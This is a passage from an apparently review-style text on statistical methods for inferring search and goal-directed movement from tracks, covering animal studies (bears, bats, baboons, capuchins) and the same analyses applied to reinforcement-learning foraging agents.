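Adding points between recorded positions does not recover movement that the tag missed. If a bear walks a 2-kilometre loop between two records and ends up 100 metres from where it started, the calculation assumes it walked 100 metres in a straight line at a slow, steady speed. Cherry, a mathematician at Montana State University, contributed to a study that tested this assumption on eight grizzly bears in the Greater Yellowstone Ecosystem. The estimated search scale depended on the interval between positions and on how many of the scheduled positions the collars recorded. Scales estimated from different collars may therefore not be comparable.

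Location errors make search harder to detect. Pinaud (2008), in *Quantifying search effort of moving animals at several spatial scales*, added the errors of the Argos satellite system to an accurate GPS track, which lowered the probability of detecting search by more than 50% at every scale. The long gaps between satellite passes separately reduced detection at scales below 10 kilometres. In simulations, the method needed at least 13 positions within a search to detect it, or 7 if Pinaud first removed positions that implied impossible speeds.

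First-passage times cannot be calculated near the beginning and end of a record, because the path there does not leave the circle in both directions. On a straight path 50 units long, a radius of 5 excludes the first and last 5 units, a fifth of the path, and a radius of 20 excludes four-fifths. If a simulated run ends when the agent reaches its target, the method excludes the arrival.

Animals may also search at several scales, for example for a region with many patches and then for food within each patch. This should give several peaks, but a peak at a given scale does not necessarily mean search. *Scales of movement by elk (Cervus elaphus) in response to heterogeneity* used nested scales to separate rest, foraging and relocation. In two hours, elk moved less than 50 metres when resting, about 277 metres when foraging and about 1,628 metres when relocating. The smallest scale was hard to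 identify because GPS errors made rest difficult to detect.

### What residence time adds

First-passage time stops counting when the path first leaves the circle, even if the animal comes straight back. Barraquand and Benhamou (2008), in *Animal Movements in Heterogeneous Landscapes*, proposed residence time as a more general measure. It adds the time spent in the same circle on earlier and later visits, provided the animal did not stay outside longer than a chosen limit.

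Suppose an animal spends 20 minutes inside a circle, 3 minutes outside it and another 30 minutes inside. At a point from the first visit, the first-passage time is 20 minutes. If the limit on time outside is 10 minutes, the residence time is 50 minutes, because it includes both visits but not the time between them. If the limit is 2 minutes, the second visit is excluded and the residence time is 20 minutes. Kapota and colleagues also use "residence time" for the simpler measure without return visits, which most other writers call first-passage time, so readers have to check which definition a study used.

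Barraquand and Benhamou also changed how observers use the measure, by cutting the series of residence times into stretches with similar values and treating those with high values as time spent in profitable places. Their method assumes that an animal spends more time in places useful to it. In their simulations, it also worked with noisy data.

The observer still has to choose the radius. *Trajectory Analysis using the Residence Time Method*, another part of the adehabitatLT documentation, analyses an albatross track with a limit of four hours outside the circle. A radius of 100 kilometres gives four stretches, while radii of 50 and 250 kilometres each give five. Kapota and colleagues criticise the lack of a reliable rule for choosing the radius. They also object that the series does not show whether two high-value stretches are two visits to one place or single visits to two places.

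One method uses the peaks of the variance curve to choose the radius, then groups nearby points into places and counts the visits to each. Many long visits suggest a rich food patch, and many short ones suggest something an animal can use quickly, such as water. An animal that knows where its food is might visit several places in turn, avoiding each one after feeding there until the food has grown back. Visit counts could reveal this habit, which a variance curve would not show.

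The grouping is also sometimes wrong. When Kapota and colleagues selected places by average visit length, the method found most of the simulated food patches but occasionally included a spot where the forager had made a single long stop. Ignoring places with only one visit removes those errors. When they selected places by total time, the method missed patches with only one or two visits. In one example it missed nine patches and wrongly merged three others with their neighbours.

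### Error rates on simulated and real tracks

Kapota and colleagues also tested the variance curve on simulated foragers, whose rules they knew. Each forager took 60,000 steps on a map of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. Some moved the same way throughout and ate whatever came within range, while others searched locally after finding food.

In all 60 runs with foragers that never changed how they moved, including those with food in patches, the curve was low and flat except for a peak at radius zero caused by resting stops. The method therefore gave no false positives above radius zero. A method with a 5% false-positive rate would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in 60 runs, so a much higher rate is unlikely, at least for records this long.

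Foragers that searched locally always produced a peak, but the number of peaks was less reliable. With one level of patches, the forager searched at only one scale, yet 5 of the first 30 runs had a second, shallow peak. With patches grouped into clumps, 7 of the first 30 did. These extra peaks arose when patches were close together and the forager happened to move between them. Foragers that did search at two levels produced between two and four peaks in 29 of 30 runs. In most cases the radius at the peak was slightly larger than the searched area, so Kapota and colleagues treat this radius as a rough indication of scale. Barraquand and Benhamou had warned earlier that it does not reliably measure the size of a food patch.

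Tests on real animals need an independent record of feeding. In *Search and foraging behaviors from movement data* (2017), Bennison, Bearhop and colleagues fitted 17 northern gannets with GPS loggers and depth recorders, then used seven methods to predict where the birds were searching or diving. The search areas predicted by a hidden Markov model contained 81% of dives. First-passage time was one of the two methods that missed the most dives, but it and the hidden Markov model predicted the fewest search areas without a dive. First-passage time may have missed dives partly because Bennison and colleagues counted only the longest sixth of passage times as search.

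In *Acoustic evaluation of behavioral states predicted from GPS tracking*, Hurme, Gurarie and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on 11 fish-eating bats in Mexico. The bats carried microphones that recorded feeding buzzes, the rapid calls a bat makes as it attacks prey. The variance curve, averaged over 15 trips, peaked at a radius of 250 metres. The researchers classed points with a passage time above 142 seconds as foraging. They could not calculate a passage time for 99 of the roughly 12,000 positions because these were too close to the start or end of a trip.

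They scored each method by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of buzzes that fell in predicted foraging and the share of buzz-free positions that fell in predicted commuting. Guessing would score 50%. The median score was 61.5% for first-passage time and 67.3% for the best method, a hidden Markov model. The difference was not statistically significant.

These scores probably understate both methods' accuracy. The microphones were on for only a tenth of the time and would have missed about a quarter of foraging bouts, and a hunting bat does not buzz at every position. But some errors were real, since bats also attacked prey during straight outward flights that every method classed as commuting. First-passage time scored as high as 84% on some trips. Hurme and colleagues suggest that its accuracy varied so much because they used a single radius and threshold for every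 bat.

### Comparing a peak with simulated walks

The variance curve has a highest point even when the path involves no search. An uncorrelated random walk has a variance of about 0.05, in base-10 logarithms, at any radius much larger than its steps, because its crossing times differ by chance. A correlated random walk is almost straight at small scales, so its variance starts near zero and rises towards the same level. In a short record, chance adds bumps to both curves. An observer therefore needs to know how high a peak the agent's ordinary movement would produce without search.

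An observer can test this by simulating correlated random walks fitted to the same path. The observer records the agent's step lengths and turning angles at equal time intervals, then builds simulated paths of the same duration by drawing at random from these steps. Each step should keep the turn that followed it, in case the agent turns more when it moves slowly. The RDocumentation index for adehabitatLT lists a function that instead simulates such walks from a fitted model.

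The observer then calculates the variance curve of every artificial path, with the same radii and spacing, and records its highest point. The comparison uses the highest point at any radius because the observer also chose the real path's radius after seeing its curve. If 12 of 999 artificial paths have a peak at least as high as the real path's, the p-value is $(12+1)/(999+1) = 0.013$.

The simulated walks contain the same kinds of steps as the real path but in random order. If the real path's peak is well above theirs, its slow or winding steps were clustered more than chance would explain. Pauses also need special treatment, because if the log records a long pause as 50 steps of zero length, the simulation will scatter those steps along the path and the real pause will look exceptional. Drawing each pause as a single event with its full duration avoids this.

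This kind of clustering has many possible causes, including rest, difficult ground and the walls of a simulated world. Ecologists also interpret the same measurement in different ways. *Detecting changes in the annual movements of terrestrial migratory species* treats long passage times in caribou as a sign that the animals have settled in a seasonal range, and short ones as a sign of migration. The researchers could interpret passage times this way because they already knew how caribou spend the year. *Inference from habitat-selection analysis depends on foraging strategies* warns against inferring which habitats animals select solely from how long they spend in them.

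Even real search may not be a response to finding food. Thums (2011) found a negative relationship between search by southern elephant seals and a proxy for how often they met prey. One explanation is that the seals searched where past experience led them to expect food. A reflex triggered by a meal could produce the same variance curve as search guided by expectation.

The absence of a peak is just as ambiguous. An agent that travels straight to a known target at constant speed crosses every circle of radius $r$ in the same time, $2r$ divided by its speed. The variance is therefore zero at every radius and has no peak, even though this may be the most goal-directed path of all. Kapota and colleagues make a similar point about an animal that knows exactly where its food is and makes short, straight trips into and out of a patch. A flat curve doesn't show that the agent had a destination either,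 since an agent walking straight ahead without a target would produce the same curve.

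## Testing whether a path heads for a particular place

Straight travel to a target leaves the variance curve flat, so observers need other tests to detect it. The simplest measure is straightness, the straight-line distance between the start and end of a path divided by the distance walked. An agent that walks 100 metres and ends 41 metres from its start has a straightness of 0.41. Ecologists also use net squared displacement, the square of that straight-line distance, and plot how it grows with time. Both measures are high for an agent that heads for a place, but also for one that merely tends to keep its heading.

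### How far an aimless walker gets

Benhamou (2018), in *Mean squared displacement and sinuosity of three-dimensional random search movements*, gives a formula for how far persistence alone carries a walker. Let $c$ be the average cosine of the turning angle, which is 1 for a walker that never turns and 0 for one that turns in any direction with equal probability. For two steps that are $k$ steps apart, the cosine of the angle between them averages $c^k$, because each turn weakens the influence of the earlier heading by the same factor. If every step has length 1, each step adds 1 to the expected squared displacement and each pair of steps $k$ apart adds $2c^k$. For $n$ steps this gives

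$$E(R_n^2) = n + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-k)\,c^k = \frac{n(1+c)}{1-c} - \frac{2c\,(1-c^n)}{(1-c)^2}$$

When $c$ is 0.9, the turning angles have a standard deviation of about 26 degrees. After 100 steps, the expected squared displacement is 1,900 − 180 = 1,720, so this walker ends about 41 units from its start (the root mean square distance, which is the square root of the average squared distance). An uncorrelated walker ends about 10 units away. Persistence therefore makes the path about four times as straight, although neither walker was heading for a particular place.

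The formula is the same in two and three dimensions. It assumes that left and right turns balance and that step lengths are unrelated to one another and to the turns. If step lengths vary around the same average, the expected displacement is larger still.

### Separating a preferred direction from persistence

A persistent walker and an oriented one spread at different rates over long paths. Suppose a third walker has no persistence but leans toward the east, so that the cosine of the angle between its heading and east averages 0.4. Its expected squared displacement is $n + 0.16\,n(n-1)$. The root-mean-square distances from the start are then:

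| Steps | Uncorrelated | Persistent ($c$ = 0.9) | Biased toward east |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 41 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 137 | 401 |

After 100 steps, the persistent and biased walkers are typically equally far from their starting points, so straightness does not distinguish them. Over the next 900 steps, that distance grows by a factor of about 3.3 for the persistent walker and almost 10 for the biased one.

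In 2006, Benhamou proposed a test that treats the last position on a path as a possible goal. The observer works backward from there, calculating the straight-line distance to each earlier position. If the walker was only persistent, these distances should grow as its turning angles predict. If they keep growing almost in proportion to the distance walked, the walker was probably oriented.

Working backward also helps when animals head for different destinations, a pattern that pooling their headings would hide. If ten birds fly from a colony to ten islands, each bird's distance from its own end point shrinks steadily as it travels. Benhamou found that the procedure could detect orientation from a small sample of short paths.

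The test cannot easily distinguish travel toward a distant place from travel in a constant compass direction, because both produce nearly straight paths. It also works best if the path ends where the animal chose to stop. If a record ends because the tag's battery failed, there is no particular reason to think the last position was the goal.

An observer with a candidate goal in mind can instead estimate persistence and attraction together. In one such model, the expected heading is the direction of the sum of two arrows, one of length 1 along the previous heading and one of length $\beta$ pointing to the goal. If the walker was heading east and the goal lies due north, a $\beta$ of 0.5 gives an expected heading 27 degrees north of east, and a $\beta$ of 2 gives 63 degrees. When $\beta$ is zero, the model reduces to a correlated random walk. The observer computes the $\beta$ that makes the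 recorded headings most probable and checks whether it is clearly above zero.

### Finding where the animal turned toward its destination

An animal may wander for most of a day before it sets off for a particular place, which would weaken any test that uses the whole path. Byrne, Noser and colleagues (2009) therefore developed a test for when a path becomes directed at a location, described in *How did they get here from there?* They wanted an objective rule because observers who judge this by eye can easily argue in a circle, treating a place as the goal because the path seems to lead there.

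The change-point test starts at a stopping place and works backward. The observer takes the last $k$ steps and the $q$ steps before them. $R_k$ and $R_q$ are the straight-line lengths of these two stretches, and $R_{k+q}$ is the straight-line length of both together. If the stretches point the same way, $R_k + R_q$ equals $R_{k+q}$, and if the animal turned between them, the sum is larger. The observer moves back one position at a time, increasing $k$, until the sum exceeds $R_{k+q}$ by more than chance would explain. That position is a change point, and the procedure starts again from there.

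Suppose a monkey takes four 50-metre steps north and then four 50-metre steps east, which bring it to a fruit tree. The two stretches add up to 400 metres, but the straight-line distance from start to tree is only 283. To see how often chance would produce a sum this large, the observer shuffles the eight steps. Only 2 of the 70 ways to divide them into two groups of four give a sum as large as 400, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With six steps in each direction, it would be 0.002.

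Shuffling treats all steps as interchangeable, but in a correlated random walk they are not, because neighbouring steps point in similar directions. A walker with no destination can therefore also have significant change points, for example if its path bends gradually from north to east. As with the earlier tests, simulating correlated walks can show how often this happens.

Noser and Byrne, in *Change point analysis of travel routes reveals novel insights into foraging strategies*, applied the test to a troop of about 25 chacma baboons in South Africa. They followed the troop for 35 days in two dry seasons and recorded its position every five minutes. In the analysis, they worked back from the cliff where the troop slept. With $q$ set to 6 and a significance level of 0.01, they found 222 change points. The baboons were eating fruit at 32% of these, roughly twice the share at random control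 points on the same routes.

At another 29% of the change points, the baboons were just walking. When the next change point was at fruit, it was 1,348 metres away on average. Even the tallest trees on the plain were visible from at most 304 metres, so the sight of the fruit could not have caused the turns there. Many of these turns were close to car tracks or valleys, and Noser and Byrne think the baboons used such landmarks to correct their course. A change point therefore shows where a path bent, but the observer needs other evidence to explain why.

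The result also depends on $q$. Noser and Byrne used 6 because earlier work had found that this value made the test most sensitive to this troop's turns, and they advise other researchers to choose $q$ separately for each data set. With $q$ at 6, the test sometimes marked the position next to the apparent turn, so they also considered what the baboons were doing two positions before and after.

*Taï chimpanzees change their travel direction for rare feeding trees* (Ban, Boesch and colleagues, 2016) applies the test to 275 full days of following five female chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire. Ban and colleagues argue that a turn at a feeding tree is evidence that the chimpanzee had been heading for it, even though she turned only once she was there, because the test registers a turn only after a fairly straight approach. In a second analysis, they looked for trees where the chimpanzee had turned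 both on the way and on arrival.

In both analyses, females were more likely to turn for rare tree species and for fatty fruit. In the second, they were also more likely to turn if the tree had a large crop or if its species had been fruiting for some time. We would expect this effect of time if the chimpanzees were learning which trees had fruit. It is also hard to explain by persistence, which doesn't depend on how long a species has been fruiting. Still, Ban and colleagues call their approach exploratory because it is so difficult to know a foraging animal's goal.

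### Comparing the steps taken with the steps available

With a step-selection model, an observer can test a candidate goal at every step of a path. At each position, the observer draws a set of steps the animal could have taken, using its usual step lengths and turning angles. The observer then calculates how much each step, real or possible, would have reduced the distance to the candidate goal. If $x_i$ is this reduction for step $i$, the model gives the probability of choosing that step as

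$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j}}$$

The sum includes the real step and the possible ones. Suppose the real step brought the animal 8 metres closer to the goal, and three possible steps would have left it 3 metres closer, 2 metres farther away and 9 metres farther away. If $\beta$ is zero, the goal makes no difference and each step has a probability of 25%. If $\beta$ is 0.1 per metre, the real step has a probability of 46%. A computer finds the $\beta$ that makes the whole set of real steps most probable, and a value clearly above zero is evidence of attraction.

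This comparison accounts for persistence because the possible steps start from the animal's current heading. An aimless walker that happens to face the candidate goal will probably approach it for a while, but most of its possible steps also lead that way, so its real steps don't end closer to the goal than expected. If we only counted the steps that reduced the distance, we would mistake this approach for pursuit.

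If the animal really is heading for the goal, its turns will be small partly because of the attraction. Possible steps based on those turns will also lead toward the goal, which makes the attraction look weaker than it is. Ecologists can correct for this by adding step length and the cosine of the turning angle to the model as predictors. They can also add the difficulty of the ground or the presence of a trail, so that they don't attribute to the goal movement that those features explain.

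The recording interval also matters, because step-selection models suit records in which each step has a reasonable chance of reflecting a decision. A tag that logs ten positions a second divides one decision into hundreds of nearly identical steps, and treating these as independent choices would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. An agent on a grid is easier to analyse, because it makes one choice per move and the observer can list every legal alternative instead of sampling them.

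### Monkeys and the food they could not see

Primatologists have studied whether monkeys travel to remembered food by comparing the monkeys with simulated foragers that have no memory. In *Integrating information about location and value of resources by white-faced saki monkeys*, Cunningham and Janson (2007) did this for a group of six monkeys on a 12.8-hectare island in a Venezuelan lake, using two models Janson had created.

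In the first model, a forager leaves a tree in a random direction and walks straight until it detects food. It notices everything within a strip 60 metres wide, a width based on how far the group spread out and how far its members could probably see. From a map of the food trees and water holes, the model calculates the probability that each one will be the first the forager finds, and the average distance the forager will travel.

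The simulated forager travelled about 21 metres to its next food, but the sakis travelled about 80. In roughly two-thirds of their moves, the model gave their destination a probability of zero, because a forager on that course would have detected something else first. If the sakis had been minimizing their travel, they would have travelled less than the simulated forager. They were therefore passing up nearby food. An observer who defined the goal as the nearest food would have mistaken this for aimlessness.

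However, a saki could be fussy without any memory, by wandering past poor trees until it came upon a good one. Cunningham and Janson therefore tested whether sakis were more likely to visit a tree they had visited recently, after allowing for its distance and crop size. The odds of a visit were significantly higher if the tree had more than 100 fruits and the monkey had fed there in the previous three days. A wanderer that only recognised good trees on arrival would not favour the ones it had already visited.

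The second model tests how direct the routes to preferred trees and water holes were. The sakis usually stopped several times on the way, and their routes averaged five legs. For each total distance, the computer built 200 random routes by drawing leg lengths and turns from the sakis' own movements. It then ranked the real route among them by straightness. If only five random routes were straighter than the real one, its directness would be hard to explain by the sakis' ordinary tendency to keep going forward. Cunningham and Janson concluded that the group travelled efficiently to its preferred sites.

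Experiments can give firmer evidence because the researcher decides where to put the food. In a 1998 experiment that Noser and Byrne summarise, Janson put out feeding platforms for a group of wild capuchin monkeys. The monkeys generally went to the nearest platform, even when they had found larger rewards at more distant ones, so they did not seem to plan the shortest overall route.

To rule out sight and smell, researchers also need to know how far away the animals can detect food. In *Experimental analysis of food detection in capuchin monkeys*, Janson and Di Bitetti (1997) set out platforms where a group of 22 capuchins had never seen one, and recorded what happened whenever the group came within 100 metres. The average detection field was 82 metres, which Cunningham and Janson treat as the full width of the strip that a travelling group searches.

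In a later experiment, Janson gave a capuchin group in Argentina eight feeding sites, most of them at least 200 metres apart. The researchers put out banana pieces only once the group had come within 50 metres of a site (Janson, 2019, *Foraging Benefits of Ecological Cognition in Fruit-Eating Primates*). The monkeys therefore could not see or smell the food when they set off. An observer can do something similar with an artificial agent by moving or hiding the target.

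The reward at each site grew with the time since the group's last visit. Half of the sites gained one piece of banana an hour and the other half gained one every two hours, and both stopped growing after 48 hours. The monkeys' choices could therefore show whether they kept track of time. Suppose two sites are equally far away, and the group visited the fast one 6 hours ago and the slow one 48 hours ago. The fast site now offers 6 pieces and the slow site 24. A monkey that remembers only which site is usually better should choose the fast one, but one that also keeps track of time should choose the slow one. Partway through the 68 days, the researchers swapped the fast and slow sites, in case the monkeys liked some places for other reasons.

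The analysis resembled a step-selection model but used whole journeys instead of single steps. Janson (2016), in *Capuchins, space, time and memory*, reports that the group's 212 choices best fitted a model in which the monkeys remembered where each site was, how productive it was and how long ago they had been there. This is much better evidence that the monkeys travelled to remembered places than a straight path could be, though it comes from a single group whose members moved together.

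The amount of food the monkeys collected would have been a less sensitive test. Janson calculated that a group using all three kinds of information would have obtained only 13% more food per unit of time than one using distance alone. Very different kinds of memory can lead to nearly equal success, so the observer has to examine individual choices to tell them apart.

A group of mangabey monkeys in Uganda moved into an area they didn't know. *The advantages of a spatial memory*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, reports that the monkeys travelled farther each day there than in their old range. This fits the idea that they had relied on memory to find fig trees in the old range. But the move wasn't a controlled experiment, so the two areas may have differed in other ways, such as how much fruit they held.

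### Directed paths without a remembered goal

An animal's path can head for a place the animal doesn't remember or even want to reach. Trails, ridges and valleys can lead an animal along a straight line that happens to end at water or food. For example, the hunters in Ross and Winterhalder's study travelled quickly along ridges, and any site at the end of a ridge would have appeared to attract them. Including the terrain in a step-selection model helps only if the animal could sometimes have left the ridge.

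If an animal can see or smell the goal, the tests may correctly detect attraction without providing evidence of memory. The distance at which a goal can be detected can vary greatly within one study. On the plain where Noser and Byrne worked, observers lost sight of a waving white flag after about 104 metres on average, but on the nearby hill, some fig trees were visible from more than a kilometre away. A straight approach to a fig tree is therefore better evidence of memory on the plain than on the hill.

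An animal may also follow a familiar route without knowing where its destination lies. Noser and Byrne cite a study of spider monkeys in Ecuador in which 95% of the recorded locations were within 50 metres of a route the monkeys used repeatedly. An animal on such a route could use each landmark as a cue for the next stretch and keep reaching the same fruit tree by a fairly direct path. Every test described so far could then indicate that it was heading for the tree.

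Interrupting a journey can help show whether an animal knows where its destination lies or only the route to it. The baboons Noser and Byrne studied sometimes met a rival troop near a water hole and ran away. If they had known the direction and distance to the water, they could then have gone straight to it from their new position. Instead, they waited for a long time and resumed their original route. Noser and Byrne conclude that the baboons remember how landmarks and destinations connect, as on a map of an underground railway, rather than the distance and direction to each one.

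Another test compares the direction in which an animal sets out with the direction to its next destination. De Raad followed another South African baboon troop on foot and found that the two directions differed significantly when the baboons left a destination, which also suggests that they were following a network of routes. They could still have had the water hole in mind as their goal the whole time but known only one way to reach it.

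An animal in a group can follow others toward a goal it knows nothing about. Lewis and colleagues call it "local enhancement" when an animal becomes interested in a place because of what others do there. Ban and colleagues checked for this by recording whether other chimpanzees were already in a tree when the female arrived, and found no effect on her turns. They also note that competition can keep a large group moving forward, because each animal looks for food the others have not reached. The group's path would then be unusually straight even if none of its members had a destination.

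The choice of whom to track can add to this problem. Noser and Byrne recorded the position of the last baboon in the troop, whose path gives little evidence of what it knew. de Raad carried the GPS unit while walking among the baboons, so the record is strictly of the observer's own movements.

An observer who chooses the candidate goal after seeing the path can find attraction in a completely random walk. If the observer names the path's end point as the goal, the reductions in distance to it add up to the distance between start and end. An uncorrelated walker that takes 100 unit steps and ends 10 units from its start has then approached the goal by an average of 0.1 units per step. The persistent walker that ended 41 units away has approached by an average of 0.41.

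Choosing a direction from a path and then testing the same path for movement in that direction can produce far more false positives than the nominal significance level suggests. Suppose an observer draws a line from the start of an uncorrelated walk to its end, then tests whether the walker moved in that direction more than expected by chance. A one-sided test with a nominal error rate of 5% will report a preferred direction in about 26% of such walks.

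One remedy is to propose goals from one part of the record and test them on another. Another is to give the simulated walks the same advantage as the real ones. Cunningham and Janson did this by measuring the straightness of each random route to wherever it ended, so the comparison was fair even though the real routes had been selected for ending at preferred sites.

### Goals that the tests miss

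An agent that has to go around an obstacle may move away from its goal at first. Suppose the goal is 10 units to the east, behind a wall that the agent can pass only by going 8 units north, 10 east and 8 south. During the first 8 moves, the straight-line distance to the goal rises from 10 to 12.8 units, which would be evidence against the goal in a step-selection model. The straightness of the whole path is 10/26, or 0.38, which is lower than the typical value of about 0.69 for an aimless walker that takes 26 steps with a $c$ of 0.9.

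The observer can avoid this error by using the length of the shortest available route instead of the straight-line distance. In this example, this length falls by 1 with every move, from 26 to 0. But the measure assumes that the agent knows about the wall. If the agent does not, it will walk up to the wall and then look for a way around, and its early moves will look wrong even though it was pursuing the goal as well as it could.

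A test can also miss a goal when the agent has more than one. If an agent travels back and forth between two places, each trip toward one is a trip away from the other, and the average attraction to either over the whole record may be close to zero. Splitting the path at its change points and testing each stretch separately would reveal both goals. That doesn't work for an agent that steers between two goals to keep both options open. If the goals lie 60 degrees to either side of its course, each unit it moves brings it only about half a unit closer to each, so the observer should test both goals in the same model.

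The change-point test can miss a goal that lies on the way to another, because the animal doesn't turn there. The baboons visited at least one water hole every day, and they usually sped up and travelled in especially straight lines before reaching it. Yet drinking was no more common at change points than at the random control points. Many of the water holes lay on straight stretches between other destinations, and the baboons often drank quickly and moved on. They may already have had a more distant goal in mind, but Noser and Byrne point out that a habitual route past the water would look the same.

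The same ambiguity affects claims about planning. Captive vervet monkeys that could see three grapes at once did not always start with the nearest, and the original researchers inferred that the monkeys had planned three steps ahead. According to Noser and Byrne, nobody has replicated this finding. In Boyer and Walsh's simulation, a forager that chose only its next tree still developed regular travel routes through many trees. An orderly sequence of visits can therefore come from decisions made one at a time.

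A test can only detect goals that the observer thought to propose. The springbok in Namibia returned to their water points, an obvious candidate for a goal in dry country, but Meyer and colleagues found that these points accounted for only 3% of the predictable part of the animals' movement. A researcher who tested only the water points would have missed the springbok's resting places, which affected their movement at least as much.

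## Movement statistics applied to reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers who train an agent by reinforcement learning know what earns it reward and can log every move it makes. They avoid many of the problems of tracking animals, but the simulated world and the training method create new ones.

### Runs, walls and episode limits

An agent on a grid usually moves one cell at a time or stays where it is. The distance between consecutive positions is then always 0 or 1, which makes it a poor measure of the scale of the agent's movement. Observers can instead measure runs, the unbroken stretches of movement in one direction. An agent that moves east three times, north twice, east once and south once has made runs of 3, 2, 1 and 1. If an agent picks one of four directions at random for every move, on average one run in 4 is longer than one cell, and one in 64 is longer than three.

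Run lengths misrepresent diagonal travel, because an agent on a grid has to follow a staircase path, in which almost every run has length 1. One remedy is to combine several moves into a single step, but the observer then has to choose a time scale, as with an animal's tracking tag.

Walls limit the length of runs. The longest possible run is 22 cells on a 23-by-23 grid and 95 on a 96-by-96 grid, so neither grid allows the hundredfold range that ecologists commonly require of a power law. Time limits can also cut runs short, because training usually consists of episodes, separate attempts after which the program resets the world.

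If a wall or the end of an episode cuts a run short, the recorded length is only a minimum. The observer can allow for this by using the probability of a run at least that long, instead of the probability of exactly that length. If $m$ of the $n$ runs are complete, the estimate for a power law becomes

$$\mu = 1 + \frac{m}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(l_i/l_{min})}$$

In the earlier example of ten steps, the exponent was 1.70. If a wall had cut short the longest step, it would be 1.63.

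Some programs avoid walls by joining opposite edges of the arena, so that an agent leaving on the right reappears on the left. Its raw coordinates then jump by almost the arena's full width, and an observer who doesn't correct for this will record a very long step that the agent didn't take.

### Exploration noise

A reinforcement learner has to try actions that do not yet look promising, so many training methods add randomness to its choices. In the common ε-greedy method, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Since each random action is independent of the last, the agent rarely strays far from its usual path.

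Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, modified ε-greedy exploration so that the agent repeats each random action for a random number of moves. Inspired by models of Lévy flights in animals, they made the probability of $n$ moves proportional to $n^{-2}$. About 61% of random actions last one move, 6% last at least 10 and 0.6% last at least 100. On a 23-by-23 grid with a single reward, agents that explored this way covered the grid better and learned more successfully than ε-greedy agents.

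An agent that explores this way makes Lévy-like runs before it has learned anything. A power-law fit could identify the process correctly, but the run lengths come from a random-number generator that the programmers chose. Even a little of this noise could mislead an observer later in training, because estimates of a power-law tail depend mostly on rare long runs. Dabney and colleagues also warn that an agent may keep running into a wall for thousands of moves. In a position log, that looks like a long pause, which can produce a false peak in first-passage times.

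Researchers still use heavy-tailed noise. *Leveraging Temporally Extended Behavior Sharing for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that repeat actions for durations drawn from a power-law-like distribution, whose shape the training method adjusts automatically. The exponent fitted to such an agent's log could therefore change during training even if the layout of rewards stayed the same.

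The simplest remedy is to freeze the agent's policy and switch off the added noise before recording. This doesn't suit agents that have to keep learning indefinitely, because freezing them would remove the behaviour under study. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a foraging environment for such agents. For them, the observer could instead log which moves were random and analyse early and late periods separately.

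### Blind searchers that learned from reward

The agents that Muñoz-Gil and colleagues trained in 2023 searched without any information about where targets were. Their policy gives only the probability of turning after each number of small steps in the same direction, so an observer can calculate the step-length distribution exactly:

$$\Pr(L = N) = \pi(\text{turn} \mid N)\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\pi(\text{continue} \mid n)$$

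If an agent turns with probability 0.5 after one small step and 0.1 after two, the chance of a step of length 2 is (1 − 0.5) × 0.1, or 5%.

Before training, the agents turned with a probability of 1% at every count, so their steps had an average length of 100. Training ran for 12,000 episodes of 20,000 small steps each. In the policy that the researchers examined most closely, training changed the turning probabilities for counts up to about 100 but left those for much higher counts at 1%, because the agent so rarely reached them. A Lévy fit would therefore have mainly described the part of the policy that training had not changed.

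The agents could learn a Lévy walk, and they reproduced one almost perfectly when the researchers rewarded them for imitating it. But in every environment, the best existing strategy was a mixture of two exponentials, and the best of ten trained agents beat it in all but one. The clearest sign of learning in the step lengths was that the agents tended to turn at the restart distance, which they could do without representing a target.

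*Learning to reset in target search problems* (2025) describes agents that learn near-optimal search strategies, including when to abandon a search and start again. If the return to the start is instantaneous, it appears in the log as a jump that an observer could mistake for a long step.

In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026) let searching agents see other agents within a 45-degree cone and whether those agents had recently found a target. The searching agents still could not see the targets themselves. Fifty agents learned independently in a square 50 units wide with 100 targets. In the cooperative version, a target that one agent had just used remained available to the others.

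Agents that could see only a short distance learned the same kind of walk as a blind agent. In one cooperative setting, the strategy reversed when the visual range reached 6 units. The agents turned at almost every step until they saw a successful agent, then went straight toward it. Their rate of finding targets also rose sharply at that range.

Agents with a narrow cone of vision perform an unbiased random walk until they see a successful neighbour. Comparing those stretches with a simple random walk would therefore reveal nothing unusual, even though these agents were using more information than the blind agents, whose steps had a clear preferred length. Some of the turning may be a way of looking around, since each turn points the cone in a new direction.

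The agents also gathered in clusters. The researchers measured this with the Clark–Evans index, which is the average distance from an agent to its nearest neighbour divided by the average expected if the agents were scattered at random. Values below 1 indicate clustering. With 25 agents in the same square, the expected distance is 5 units, so an observed average of 4 would give an index of 0.8.

The agents seem to have clustered because they were looking for targets, rather than company. Training rewarded them only for finding targets, and they went straight toward successful agents but kept turning when they saw only unsuccessful ones. The clustering statistic correctly ruled out random placement, but an observer also needed to know what the agents had seen to work out why they gathered.

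### Learning when to leave a patch

According to the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, a forager should leave a patch with declining yield when the patch's current rate of reward falls below the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time. For example, if the reward falls by 1% with every step spent in a patch, the best stay is about 86 steps when the next patch is 50 steps away and about 115 steps when it is 100 steps away.

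Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained 12 agents in a simulated world 32 metres across with two such patches. Entering one patch restored the other to its full yield, and each patch's colour showed its current yield. In tests with the patches 6 to 12 metres apart, the trained agents stayed in a patch about 10 steps longer for each extra metre of distance. On average, they left 15.8 steps later than the theorem prescribes.

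Discounting explains most of this delay. Training methods commonly multiply a future reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step before it arrives. Because the agent must travel to reach a fresh patch, discounting makes that patch worth less than the theorem assumes, and the agent is right to stay longer. When Wispinski and colleagues included each agent's discount rate in the prediction, the average difference shrank to 0.9 steps and was no longer statistically significant.

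A patch-leaving time is a residence time in a place that the observer knows to be rewarding. The theorem predicts a specific leaving time, which allows a much stricter test than checking whether the agent lingers. But the correction worked because the researchers knew the discount rates. An observer who had to estimate an unknown agent's rate from its leaving times could explain almost any long stay by choosing a suitable rate.

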